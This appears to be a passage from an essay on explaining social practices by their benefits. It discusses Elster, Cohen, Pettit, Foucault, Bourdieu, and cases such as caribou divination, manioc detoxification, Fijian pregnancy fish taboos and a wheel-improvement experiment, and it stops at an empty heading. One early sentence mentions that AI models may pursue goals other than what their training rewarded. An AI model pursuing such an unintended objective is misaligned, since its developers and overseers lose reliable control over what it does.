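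Neander's argument about the frog helps to explain why. An animal can't perceive how many descendants an action will bring, just as a frog can't see nutrition. Selection can only favour responses that some animals already have to things they can detect, such as sweetness, warmth or small, dark moving objects. Those things were correlated with reproductive success in the conditions where the responses spread. When conditions change, the animal keeps responding to them, even if this no longer helps it to reproduce.

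Papineau links function to objective most directly. He holds that what a desire was selected to bring about is also what the person wants. Learning can do this selecting as well as evolution, because a desire can gain its function when its result has rewarded the person in the past. A desire for food moves the body, gets food into it, supplies nutrients and eventually raises fitness. If all these effects counted, everyone who wanted food would also want descendants. Papineau's rule about specific functions avoids this by counting only an early effect, getting food. Critics object that selection could not have favoured some desires for their results, such as the desire to die. Papineau might answer that people build new desires from concepts that older desires have already given meaning. Even if this works, his account makes food an objective but not reproduction.

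Nicholas Shea, another British philosopher, adds a condition on present behaviour. In his account of representation, the outcomes that matter must normally be both *robust* and *stabilised*. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to different inputs and under different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, and one that also reacts to changes in light barely passes. An outcome is stabilised by selection, by learning or by having helped the system to survive. Shea also requires something inside the system to relate to its surroundings in a way the system can use, for example by carrying information about them. He is explaining representation rather than objectives, but robustness is much closer to steering than a history of selection is.

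The gap between selected function and current objective is just as wide for practices, and it also appears in AI models, which may pursue something other than what their training rewarded. Even if the rain ceremony was selected because it produced solidarity, that history does not imply that the villagers would dance less once a weekly market brought their families together. Over several generations, villages with smaller ceremonies might do better and others might copy them, so that the region appeared to be adjusting to the market. But some village would have to try a smaller ceremony first, for whatever reason, and nobody there would need to respond to solidarity. If a village instead cut back its ceremony within a season or two of the market's opening, with no smaller ceremony to copy, selection among villages could not explain the change. An investigator would then have reason to look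 inside the village for whatever was tracking how united it was.

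## Explaining a social practice by its benefit to the group

Social scientists often explain a practice by its benefit to a group, even when they have found nothing inside the group that tracks this benefit. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* gives as classic examples Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists to promote solidarity and Marx's view that the state serves the interests of the ruling class. According to *Functional Explanation in Economics*, economists known as the "new institutionalists" also explain economic arrangements by their efficiency. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, read Durkheim differently. They say he thought that the division of labour produces solidarity but was careful not to assume that it arose in order to do so, and that he told sociologists to investigate a practice's cause and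 function separately.

Many explanations in social science do not separate a practice's benefit from its cause. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, the Irish philosopher Pettit (2000) lists several. He credits one to Durkheim, that societies have religious rituals because rituals promote solidarity. Another, from the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, is that societies have peacemaking ceremonies because these change how enemies feel about each other. Nobody supposes that anyone designed the ceremonies for this purpose, and in most cases there is no evidence that selection favoured them for it either. Pettit calls this the problem of the empty black box, because the theorist explains the practice by its benefit but can't name a mechanism that connects them. The best-known critic of such explanations is the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster.

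### Elster's five conditions

In 1983 Elster set out what a successful explanation of this kind would have to contain. As Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa report his scheme, the function F explains why a group Z has the practice X if and only if:

1. X produces F.
2. F benefits Z.
3. The people who carry on X do not intend F.
4. The members of Z do not recognise F, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
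5. F maintains X through a feedback loop that passes through Z.

The third and fourth conditions describe an unwitting strategy if the people who carry on the practice are also the people who benefit. But these can be different people. For example, teachers could hold a school ceremony that they know helps a ruling class, without caring that it does, while the ruling class never notices. Under the qualification in the fourth condition, villagers can know that their village is united and still meet the condition, because they don't attribute that unity to the ceremony.

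Elster thought that competition between firms could meet all five conditions. Suppose the founder of a shop sets prices by adding a fixed percentage to his costs, because his father did. The rule happens to earn more than his rivals' rules, though nobody in the shop has compared them. The shop grows and opens branches that use the same rule, while its rivals close. Profit then explains why the rule is common, even though nobody chose it for that reason.

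For the rain ceremony, we don't know whether the fifth condition holds. Perhaps people who stay away lose their neighbours' help and come back the next year, or perhaps villages that give up the ceremony quarrel and break apart. Either story would complete the explanation, but only if someone showed that it happened. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think Elster's main complaint is that social scientists assume the feedback loop without demonstrating it. The loop corresponds to the second half of Wright's analysis, which requires that a thing be there because of what it does, and without it the other four conditions describe only an accidental benefit.

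Evidence for the first condition is easy to mistake for evidence for the fifth. In *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (2004), a set of seminar notes with an instructor's replies, the student Elizabeth Holzer recalled a cereal advertisement that cited a study in which children who ate breakfast did better at school. The finding turned out to be due to social class. The instructor replied that this was a doubt about whether breakfast helps at all. A functional explanation would explain why children eat breakfast by its effect on their schoolwork. It would therefore also have to show how doing well at school leads to eating breakfast, which even a perfect experiment on breakfast and marks could not establish.

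The requirement of a feedback loop also rules out some explanations that sound reasonable. Marxists sometimes explained government policies that hurt capitalists by saying the policies helped them in the long run. Elster objected that a theorist who is free to choose the time scale can make any policy look beneficial. He also pointed out that feedback works only through effects that have already happened. If the state survives because it benefits capitalists, a policy that hurts them today should weaken it today, before the later benefit arrives. Only someone who could foresee the benefit would accept the loss, so the theorist has implicitly assumed a planner.

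Elster's objection is good, but its strength depends on how fast the group reacts to harm. A festival might exhaust a village for a week every year and save it from famine once in twenty years. If the yearly exhaustion is too mild to make people give the festival up, they will still be holding it when the famine comes, even if no one planned for this. The objection is stronger against explanations in which the group feels the harm quickly and has the power to respond, as capitalists usually do.

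The choice of beneficiary raises a similar problem. Gocken Coskuner, another student in the seminar, summarised Elster as saying that a Marxist could claim a policy served any of three beneficiaries. It could serve individual capitalists who wanted profits, the capitalist class, which may need to restrain individual greed, or "Capital" itself, which may need to keep its distance from the class to look legitimate. Almost any policy serves one of the three. An investigator can avoid this problem by naming the group and the period before looking at the policy.

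Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa accept the fifth condition but call the third and fourth an enormous mistake. They argue that someone involved almost always notices a recurring effect. Merton's own example of American political machines, which provided services to poor voters outside the law, includes people who knew quite well what they were doing. The two conditions also make a claim harder to refute, because a theorist can say that participants who deny having a purpose are hiding it, perhaps even from themselves.

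The shopkeeper's ignorance adds nothing to the explanation of why his pricing rule is common. If he one day notices that the rule pays, years of competition still explain why so many shops use it. But his ignorance does affect whose purpose the rule serves. Once he keeps the rule because it pays, profit is his own aim, and we can learn about it by asking him. Elster's third and fourth conditions pick out the cases where we can't learn the purpose by asking, so we have to infer it entirely from the feedback loop.

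### Cohen's consequence laws

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Elster demanded too much. Cohen was defending Marx, whom he read as explaining a society's economic structure, roughly who controls its land, tools and labour, by the fact that it promotes the growth of productive power. He admitted that Marxists had not given a good account of how this works. But he distinguished knowing why something is there from knowing how that reason operated. He wrote that someone can say giraffes developed long necks because long necks helped them feed without saying how the usefulness led to the necks. The claim may still be true, and people could have had evidence for it before anyone had thought of natural selection.

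Cohen's evidence would be a *consequence law*, a generalisation of the form:

> If X would produce F in the circumstances, then X comes about.

The law explains a practice by the fact that it *would* have the effect. This can be true before anybody has tried the practice, so the law does not require an effect to act backwards in time. For example, terraces would hold the soil on a dry hillside whether or not anyone has built them there. If people built terraces on all the hillsides where terraces would hold the soil, and on no others, we would have reason to think that holding the soil helped explain why the terraces were built, even if we had no idea what the builders were thinking.

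Elster objects that something else might cause both the practice and the circumstances in which it would be useful. Suppose an anthropologist surveys a region and finds rain ceremonies in exactly those villages where a gathering would unite scattered families. This fits a consequence law perfectly. But dry land may have scattered the families, who each had to farm wherever there was a little water, and also led them to pray for rain. The drought would then explain why a gathering would be useful and why people gather, and solidarity would not be part of the explanation.

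Cohen's answer was to look for more cases. According to the seminar notes, he recommended "appropriately consonant and discrepant parallel instances", meaning cases where the practice and the conditions for its usefulness occur together and cases where only one of them occurs. The anthropologist could look for wet valleys where herding scatters the families. If people there also hold large ceremonies, drought can't be the whole explanation, and if they don't, solidarity becomes less plausible. Scientists routinely deal with misleading correlations this way, and they don't always need to know the mechanism.

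Comparing cases works better for ceremonies than for Marx's theory of history. There are thousands of villages, but few known changes from one economic system to another, and people in later societies knew about the earlier ones. With so few independent cases, comparison alone can't easily rule out a common cause, so the mechanism matters more. Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, concludes that Cohen's laws don't adequately account for functional explanation. He thinks Elster's own view, that explaining something means describing its mechanism, is a better basis for defending the explanations Elster wanted to abolish.

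In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), Elster accepted competition between firms as such a mechanism, but thought that most functional explanations had nothing like it to rely on. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe was more optimistic, and listed several processes that could serve as mechanisms. He also suggested that if people give erratic and unconvincing reasons for a practice, and it continues even when those reasons don't apply, some consequence they haven't recognised is probably keeping it going. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but habit could produce the same pattern. People might keep holding a ceremony, and inventing reasons for it, simply because they held it last year.

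### Benefits that would restore a practice

Pettit defends functional explanation by changing what it is supposed to explain. He imagines a ball rolling along a straight line with posts on either side. Nothing disturbs the ball, so the posts do not explain why it started rolling or why it is still on course. But if something pushed the ball aside, the posts would send it back. They explain why its path is *resilient*, meaning that it would stay much the same under various disturbances.

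Pettit first used this idea to defend economists, who explain behaviour by self-interest even where people don't seem to think about their interests. Somebody who helps a friend is usually thinking about the friend. On Pettit's view, self-interest is still in the background, and helpers would begin to consider their own interests if the friendship demanded too much. American slave-holders described their conduct in largely religious terms, but Pettit thinks that economic interest can explain why slavery withstood challenges so well before the Civil War. Hanson's claim that "X is not about Y" has a similar, weaker version, in which voters may really be moved by policy, but only until it conflicts with their loyalties.

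The same reasoning applies to the benefits of a practice. Suppose that golf clubs spread only because people enjoy playing golf. The clubs also help well-off members to meet useful business contacts, but so far this has made no difference to whether the clubs survive. Then the cost of membership rises sharply. Members who think about leaving notice what the contacts are worth, and they see others leave and lose business. The clubs therefore keep more members than we would expect from the increase in cost. Pettit calls this *virtual selection*, meaning that the benefit would help the clubs survive if they were in danger, even though it had not done so before.

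Pettit assumes that the contacts played no part in the history of golf clubs. He doubts that this is true, but it is the worst case for his argument, and he wants to show that the benefit would explain something even then. It would explain only why the clubs can survive this kind of trouble, not where they came from or why they stayed open during the quiet years.

Golf clubs are an awkward model for an unwitting strategy, because the members recognise the benefit just when it begins to matter. In another of Pettit's examples, nobody needs to recognise the benefit. He supposes that the media publicise any outrageous crime, that the public reacts with outrage, and that politicians who want to be re-elected must show that they share it. They can do so in a headline or a few seconds of television only by calling for harsher penalties. He also supposes that whenever a country reduces the penalties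 for a type of crime, somebody will eventually commit an outrageous crime of that type, even if the reduction makes crime rarer overall.

Suppose that a country has harsh penalties, for whatever reason, and that newly elected politicians reduce them because criminologists have persuaded them that harsh sentences do more harm than good. Crime may even fall. But eventually the newspapers report a shocking case, voters are furious, and politicians bring the old penalties back. The harsh penalties return because they placate the public better than lenient ones. Editors want readers, voters are angry and politicians want votes, and none of them has to understand how the penalties keep coming back.

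The penalties may have begun with a king who feared rebellion, and the same chain of events would protect them today, so we can't infer their origin from their resilience. We also can't assume that a resilient practice is good for the group. In Pettit's story, the country might be safer with lenient penalties, but it returns to harsh ones because they satisfy people's anger. Satisfying that anger benefits the public only in a narrow sense.

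Pettit thinks his five regularities may well hold, but he does not present them as findings. A country that reduced its criminal sentences and kept them low through several notorious murders would be evidence against them. In general, we can learn whether a practice is resilient only from cases in which something threatened it. A ceremony may have lasted three centuries because it can recover from any crisis, or because it never faced one.

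Virtual selection also requires somebody who would restore the practice if it lapsed, which is especially hard to find when the benefit goes to a whole group. In 1945 the sociologists Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore explained social inequality by saying that high rewards persuade people to take jobs that society needs and few would otherwise want. If they were right and the differences in reward disappeared, everybody might notice the unfilled jobs, but no individual could restore the old rewards alone. Pettit concludes that the explanation works only if a government, or something like one, would restore them, and he doesn't say whether it would. Rituals are easier to explain this way because each person who stops attending bears part of the loss. Someone who stays away might feel lonely and go back without ever thinking that the ritual holds the village together.

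Pettit suggests that we can read Cohen's consequence laws as claims about resilience. This would explain how such a law could be true, since it would hold whenever a practice has the kind of effect that protects the practice. But Cohen hoped to explain why a certain economic structure comes about, and resilience explains only why the structure would be hard to get rid of once it existed.

A resilient practice also need not belong to a system that has an objective. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe goal-directed behaviour as having two features: persistence, the tendency to correct course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the ability to reach the same result by different means. The harsh penalties in Pettit's story show persistence because they come back each time, but they don't show plasticity because he has ruled out any other means of calming the public. If politicians could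 calm people just as well by visiting victims on television, they might let the penalties fall. That would show plasticity, but the objective would most likely be re-election, and it would belong to the politicians.

### Strategies without a strategist

Some influential twentieth-century social theory describes strategies that nobody devised. The French philosopher Michel Foucault wrote in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976) that power relations are "both intentional and nonsubjective". He meant that people always exercise power with some aim, but no person or committee chose the overall pattern. Foucault thought that officials, doctors and employers pursue quite explicit aims in their own small areas, and that their tactics spread and support one another until they form an arrangement that looks like a plan.

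Foucault's main example of such an arrangement comes from *Discipline and Punish* (1975). Critics had complained since the early nineteenth century that prisons turn occasional offenders into habitual ones, but governments kept building them. Foucault asked what use this failure might have. He answered that prisons produce a small, separate and well-known class of criminals. The police can watch these people and recruit informers among them, and other poor people learn to fear and despise them.

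Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), accused both Foucault and the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu of inferring purpose from benefit. Foucault asks who gains from the failure of prisons and writes as though the answer explained why they continue to fail. He gives reasons to believe the first two of Elster's conditions but leaves out the fifth. The seminar notes quote Elster's phrase for this kind of theory, "action in search of an actor". A reader who notices that the actor is missing will be tempted to invent one, such as a ruling class that secretly wants crime. Schliesser reassessed *Sour Grapes* thirty-five years later and found its criticism of Foucault less compelling than other parts of the book.

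One could defend Foucault by saying that he was describing what convicted criminals contribute to policing, not explaining why prisons exist. The criminals would then have a function in Cummins's sense, which requires no feedback loop. But this would not justify the word "strategy", because the police might only have made use of a failure that nobody wanted or could prevent.

A better defence starts from the local aims that Foucault insisted on. Police officers who depend on informers have a reason to resist reforms that would deprive them of those informers. Foucault discusses Vidocq, a convict who became head of the Paris detective force, so at least some officials knew how useful criminals could be. If such officials defended the prison whenever reformers attacked it, their resistance would work like Pettit's posts, and the usefulness of the prison's failure would help to explain why the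 prison survived. Nobody would intend the whole pattern, though somebody would intend each part of it, which is close to what Foucault's phrase means. Historians could test this explanation by finding out who opposed particular reforms and what they said to each other about them, but not just by showing that the police found criminals useful.

Bourdieu gave a fuller account of the mechanism in his study of how families arranged marriages in Béarn, the farming region of southwestern France he came from. One child, usually the eldest son, inherited the whole farm, and the others received money if they married. The heir needed a bride whose dowry would help pay his siblings. But too large a dowry could give her too much authority in the house, and might ruin the family if the marriage ended without children and they had to return it. Younger sons often stayed single and worked on the farm, which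 saved the family from paying them. Bourdieu compared a marriage to a hand of cards, in which the result depends on both the deal, such as how many daughters a family has, and how well the family plays. He denied that families were obeying fixed rules of kinship.

He also denied that they played by calculation. He thought that growing up on such farms gives people a *habitus*, a set of lasting dispositions to see, judge and act in certain ways, so that a suitable match feels right to them. Chia and Holt (2023), in *Strategy, Intentionality and Success*, build on this idea to argue that organisations can act strategically without deliberate intentions, because their members share dispositions acquired through practice. If parents and neighbours praise children for some attitudes and shame them for others, and if households with badly matched heirs lose their land, the practice's benefit can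 help sustain it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa count the first process, in which other people reward behaviour that pleases them, as a legitimate way for a practice to acquire a function.

This answers Elster's charge in principle, but the path it describes has not yet been shown to exist. Béarn is also a less mysterious case than Bourdieu's vocabulary suggests, because the families surely knew that they wanted to keep the farm together, even if they could not have stated how they judged a match. An unwitting strategy would have to involve a more remote effect of their marriages, such as preserving the ranking of rich and poor households across the region. The path from that effect back to the practice is much harder to trace.

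Béarn's later history is more informative than the years when the system worked. By around 1960, when Bourdieu did his fieldwork, young women were leaving for the towns and many of the heirs could not find wives. He described a Christmas dance at which these men stood at the edge of the floor and watched others dance. Their upbringing had prepared them to take over a farm and given them manners that the women no longer wanted. An heir who did not marry would leave no one to inherit the farm, so the dispositions that had once preserved these households were now helping to end them.

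This failure fits Bourdieu's account of habitus well. People had learned to respond to land, rank and dowries, which for generations had been reliable signs of a marriage that would keep the farm going, and many kept responding to them after they stopped being reliable. The failure does not prove that the families had stopped caring about the farm, since they may have had no good options left.

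## Practices that work without being understood: field studies and experiments

The farming families of Béarn knew that they wanted to keep their land together, so they understood part of their strategy. Anthropologists have described other practices whose followers seem to know much less about why the practices work. In a few cases, researchers have measured what a practice achieves and asked people how much of it they understand. Other researchers have tried to reproduce the process in the laboratory.

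### Burnt bones and caribou

Naskapi hunters in what is now Quebec and Labrador sometimes decided where to look for caribou by heating a caribou's shoulder blade over hot coals until it cracked and scorched. They held the bone in a pre-set orientation and read the marks as a map, according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, quoted in Machinamenta's *Randomization as an advantage in divination* (2019). The hunters believed the bone could show them where to find game. Omar Khayyam Moore, in *Divination—A New Perspective* (1957), suggested that the rite might help them for a reason they did not have in mind. Nobody can control exactly how a bone cracks, so the marks would send hunters to places that had little to do with their habits or their last success. If caribou learn to avoid places where people regularly hunt, unpredictable hunters will catch more.

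A simple model shows why. A herd is either at a lake or on a ridge, and the hunters can visit only one place each day. They never make a kill if they choose the wrong place. When they find the herd, they are more likely to make a kill at the lake, where caribou are easier to approach.

| | Herd at the lake | Herd on the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hunters go to the lake | 60% chance of a kill | 0% |
| Hunters go to the ridge | 0% | 30% chance of a kill |

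Hunters who always go to the lake will catch nothing once the herd has learned to stay on the ridge. If they instead go to the lake with probability *p*, the herd's risk is 0.6*p* at the lake and 0.3(1 − *p*) on the ridge. Both risks are 20% when *p* is one third, so the hunters will make a kill on one day in five wherever the herd goes. No other plan guarantees them as much. A fair coin would do worse, because a herd that stayed on the ridge would face a risk of only 15%.

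This assumes that the herd responds to the hunters. Suppose instead that caribou spend four days in five at the lake because the food is better there, whatever the hunters do. Hunters who always went to the lake would succeed 48% of the time, and those who randomised would still succeed only 20%. Whether the burnt bone helped the Naskapi therefore depends on how caribou behave, which an observer can't learn by studying the rite.

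Moore's article was popular. Vollweiler and Sanchez (1983), in *Divination*, listed the anthologies and introductory textbooks that had taken it up over twenty-six years, and challenged it by asking from whose perspective the rite was adaptive. Barrett and Doughty (1999), in *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making*, still called it a classic analysis. But there is little evidence for its argument. Moore had no records that compared hunts with and without the bone. According to some accounts, hunters used the bone only when food was short and otherwise relied on their detailed knowledge of animals. A hunter who reads the cracks as a map may also see in them the place where he already wanted to go, which would make his choice less random.

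The rite also had uses that randomising can't explain. The Field Museum's catalogue entry *shoulder blade* quotes a study of the closely related Montagnais of Lake St. John, who consulted oracles about the weather, illness and personal matters as well as hunting. Being unpredictable doesn't help a patient against an illness. People may have used divination for all these questions simply because they believed it gave true answers, and remembered the times when it did. In *Divination*, a survey of theories on the subject, Hong (2025) also finds functional explanations limited.

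Moore therefore described a possible effect of the rite. We would need evidence that unpredictable hunting kept the rite in use before calling this effect its selected function. We can also use the game to look for an objective. If deep snow made caribou as easy to kill on the ridge as at the lake, hunters who were steering towards food would start going to each place half the time. Hunters who followed the bone would not change their choices unless they began to read it differently, because it cracks the same way in any snow.

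### Removing cyanide from manioc

The effect is much better established for manioc (cassava), a root crop whose bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make these roots safe to eat. They scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil and drink the liquid, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them.

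Grating breaks open the plant's cells, which brings the dangerous compounds into contact with an enzyme that breaks them down and frees the cyanide. Washing carries much of the poison into the liquid, and boiling the liquid then drives it off as gas. The two days of waiting give the enzyme time to work on what is left in the starch and fibre. Boiling a whole root is much less effective, because heat destroys the enzyme before it has finished.

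This would be hard to discover by experiment. Boiling manioc removes most of the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea that follow a large dose, so the food seems safe. But enough poison remains to cause goitre and nerve damage in people who eat it for years. Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the work is meant to remove the bitterness. She drops the steps that don't affect the taste and saves a good deal of time, since Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. When her family falls ill years later, she has little reason to blame the recipe. Her neighbours' children can't learn from poisonings either, because they rarely see one where everyone follows the full method. Henrich calls such practices causally opaque, and the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, an essay on his book, uses manioc to introduce the idea.

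The history of manioc in Africa supports his account of the effect. Portuguese traders took the plant to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it. Manioc became a staple in much of the continent, and hundreds of years later chronic cyanide poisoning was still a serious problem in some areas. Some African communities have developed effective methods, but these have spread slowly. So we shouldn't assume that every old way of preparing food has been perfected.

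At least some of the Tukanoan steps probably survived because they removed poison. They are laborious, and families who skipped them would have been less healthy. However, the steps also produce a drink and a starch for baking, and people may have kept some of them for those reasons.

The women's aim is less clear. People usually just boil the sweet varieties, which contain little cyanide, so they adjust their work to the plant. People aiming for safety would do this, but so would people who go by the taste or the name of the variety. A root that was poisonous but not bitter would distinguish these possibilities. If the women gave it only a quick boil, they would be responding to the taste or the name, even if the recipe as a whole had survived because it protected them.

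### Fish that pregnant women avoid

In *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (2010), Joseph and Natalie Henrich measured both the effect of a practice and people's understanding of it in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people depend on fish for most of their protein. Many reef fish there carry ciguatera toxins, which come from microscopic organisms and build up in large predatory fish. Poisoning causes pain, weakness and a burning sensation on the skin, sometimes for months, and can harm a foetus or a nursing baby. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% said they had been poisoned at least once.

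The researchers read a list of 17 foods to 70 mothers and asked which were taboo during pregnancy. More than 87% named each of five: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. All five can be poisonous. Most of the women had also mentioned red snapper, another dangerous fish, before they heard the list. Fewer than 5% named fruit, yams or cassava. The taboos require a sacrifice, since villagers normally eat all these animals and especially prize turtles and moray eels.

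To find out whether the taboos protect women, the researchers asked 75 mothers about 269 pregnancies and every case of fish poisoning they had had. When the women were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, their chance of being poisoned was 7% a year. It was about 4.8% during the last 28 weeks of pregnancy and 2.7% during breastfeeding. (In early pregnancy many women feel sick and avoid all fish, so a low rate then would be weak evidence that the taboos work.) Nearly all the women kept the taboos, so the researchers could not compare them with women who did not, and they acknowledge that something else might have lowered the rates. But breastfeeding women needed more food and craved fish more than pregnant women did, which would normally lead to more poisoning. The taboos therefore probably do protect women, though the evidence depends on the mothers' memories.

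Henrich and Henrich's *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (2010) reports that women agreed that breaking a taboo would harm the baby but disagreed about how. The villagers' category of "poison fish", *ika gaga*, includes moray eels, barracuda, rock cod and red snapper but not sharks or turtles, yet the women thought that eating sharks or turtles would also harm the baby. About 68% of mothers could name a case or two in which breaking a taboo had harmed a baby, but many of them described the same few incidents, often with different details, and it was unclear who had seen them.

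Few women could have learned the taboos from their own experience. On average, they spent 2.7 years pregnant. If they had eaten as usual, with a 7% risk of poisoning each year, only about one in five would have been poisoned while pregnant, and not every poisoning would have visibly harmed a baby. The toxin has no taste or smell, and most fish of the forbidden kinds are harmless.

In one sense the women know what the taboos are for, because they intend to protect their babies, but they can't say how the taboos do this. Freshwater eels are not toxic, but 19% of the women called them taboo in pregnancy, and villagers think of them as similar to moray eels. The women who made this mistake agreed with their neighbours about the other foods 87% of the time, compared with 93% for the rest. They had probably received less clear advice and filled the gap by analogy, relying on a resemblance that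 usually goes with toxicity.

The taboos also change after birth. The share of women who reported a taboo on shark fell from 87% in pregnancy to 52% during breastfeeding, and for turtle it fell from 90% to 30%. Henrich and Henrich suggest that breastfeeding women need more food, so they benefit from accepting the least dangerous of these animals. The researchers acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results. The change could be a sign of steering, or women may learn one list of taboos for pregnancy and another for breastfeeding. To find out whether women adjust to danger itself, we would have to see what they do when a fish becomes more or less toxic.

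### How copying can assemble a practice

Copying can produce useful taboos that nobody designed, as long as people do not choose at random whom to copy. Suppose that half the women in a district avoid moray eel during pregnancy, and that their children are slightly healthier as a result. Girls like to learn from women whose families are doing well, so they are 10% more likely to copy a woman who avoids eel than one who eats it. The ratio of avoiders to eaters then grows by 10% in each generation. It reaches about 2.6 to 1 after ten generations and almost 11 to 1 after twenty-five, when about 92% of women avoid eel. The same process can produce taboos on barracuda and shark.

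The girls don't need to know which of a woman's habits kept her children healthy. Henrich and Henrich give the example of a boy who wants to hunt like the best hunter he knows, who makes his arrows in a certain way, gets up early, likes carrots and says prayers before he leaves. The boy can't tell which of these matters, so he does best to copy all of them if none is much of a burden. He will pick up some useless habits this way. If the prayers spread along with the way of making arrows, there has been selection of the prayers but not selection for them.

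If daughters learned only from their mothers, mistakes would gradually accumulate. But if even a small fraction of daughters also check what they learned against the practices of more successful women, that can correct the mistakes. Henrich and Henrich expect more disagreement about foods that do only a little good or harm, because the corrections are weaker for those foods.

People also copy whatever most others do. Suppose that 70% of women avoid eel, and that each girl asks three women and follows the majority. The chance that at least two of the three avoid eel is 78%, so the taboo becomes more common although nobody has considered whether it works. If only 30% of women avoided eel, the same rule would reduce that share to 22%. People can't discover a good practice by copying the majority, but copying protects any common practice, good or bad, against individual mistakes.

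The Fijian women's accounts of how they learned fit this picture fairly well. Fewer than 5% mentioned direct experience, and most had learned from their mothers and grandmothers. In two of the villages, 23% also named "wise women" and 31% named elders. People there largely agreed on who the wise women were, and were more likely to choose women who were older and known for their knowledge of medicinal plants.

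This supports only part of the feedback that Elster required. If the taboos lasted because they protected babies, women with healthier babies must have been copied more, or must have raised more daughters who kept the taboos. The researchers examined whether age, plant knowledge and schooling predicted who was considered wise, but not whether the health of a woman's children did. In the third village, Bukama, nobody mentioned wise women and only 8% mentioned elders, yet the taboos were almost the same. Henrich and Henrich suspect that a luxury hotel, which opened in 1992 and employs many of the villagers, has changed whom the villagers respect. They predict that Bukama's taboos will drift away from the safest set over the next few generations. If the taboos stay as they are, family teaching may be sustaining them on its own.

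The way a taboo is handed down doesn't tell us whether it is beneficial. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* describes fisher households in Komodo District, Indonesia, where food taboos also pass from mother to mother. Mothers there kept fish from infants because they thought it caused allergies and stomach upsets. In the wet season, 32% of mothers ate fish when their child did not. Fish is one of the most nutritious foods these families have, so the taboo probably does more harm than good.

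A taboo may have a real benefit that does not explain its survival. Pregnant Sikuani women in Colombia avoid large, carnivorous and sharp-toothed fish because they fear illness caused by the spirits that protect water animals. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* suggests that the taboo may be related to the pesticides and heavy metals that build up in such fish. But pesticides are too recent to explain the survival of an old taboo, so protection from them would be an effect of the taboo today rather than its selected function. Protection from natural mercury is a better candidate for that function, if the rivers contained enough of it to affect health.

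Whole communities can also copy one another, sometimes quickly. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “The Secret Of Our Success”* (2019) quotes Henrich's account of Irakia, a village in New Guinea where the anthropologist David Boyd was living in 1971. Its senior men worried that the village raised too few pigs, so they decided to imitate the Fore, a people famous for their pigs. They announced that everyone must sing, dance and play flutes for the pigs, that women must feed them more, and that men must plant more sweet potatoes. Pig production rose, at least in the short term.

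Nobody in Irakia tested the rules separately. The extra sweet potatoes probably helped more than the flutes, but if other villages had copied Irakia, both practices would have spread. The senior men did not understand how each rule worked, but they had noticed a shortage of pigs and changed the village's practices to correct it. Having more pigs was therefore one of their objectives and not just an effect of the rules.

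### The wheel experiment

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a technology without understanding it. They asked participants to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Moving the weights closer to the hub lowers the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to turn. Placing the weights unevenly can shift the centre of mass so that the wheel starts with a stronger push. The fastest setting balances these two effects.

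The participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two settings and the speeds they produced. In some chains, participants also received a short theory that the previous person had written about what made the wheel fast. Afterwards, each participant looked at pairs of wheels and said which would be faster, if either. Some pairs differed in moment of inertia and others in centre of mass.

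The wheels became faster along the chains and approached the maximum possible speed, but participants' understanding, as measured by the test, did not rise to match. Chains that passed on theories improved no faster than chains that did not. Most theories mentioned only one of the two properties, and people who inherited such a theory tended to explore less and to understand the wheel less well than they would have without it.

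François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that people who worked with the wheel came to understand it better, even with no predecessor to learn from, and that reproducing someone else's wheel could also improve their reasoning.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 participants at the University of Gothenburg. The wheels again became faster. Scores on the comparison test rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheel. The researchers also graded the written theories from 0 to 4, with up to two points for each property. Over the first four generations, the grades rose by about 0.4 points per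 generation, and people with better theories also built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. Participants in the fifth and last generation wrote worse theories, probably because they knew that nobody would read them.

This is a good objection to the claim that participants understood nothing, but it doesn't show that their understanding made the wheels faster. Every chain in Gothenburg passed on both settings and theories, so later participants inherited better explanations along with better wheels, and either could have improved without the other. The original comparison between chains with and without theories is more useful because it suggests that a wheel can improve without anyone passing on an explanation, though it leaves open how much each person worked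 out privately. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) accepts the original result and argues that selectively copying successful solutions is enough to improve a technology.

Unlike with the Hopi ceremonies, we know why particular features of the wheel survived. Participants could see the speed of each setting and tended to keep what worked, so the selected function of the settings they passed on is to make the wheel fast. But everyone was also trying to make the wheel fast, because the researchers had asked them to. They knew which settings worked, even if they didn't know why. The experiment therefore shows how people can reach a goal without understanding their methods, but not that a group can pursue a goal none of its members has. A closer model of an unwitting strategy would hide the speeds from participants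 and have the experimenter pass on only the fastest wheels. The wheels might still improve, but the experimenter would be the one with the objective.

### What toolmakers know

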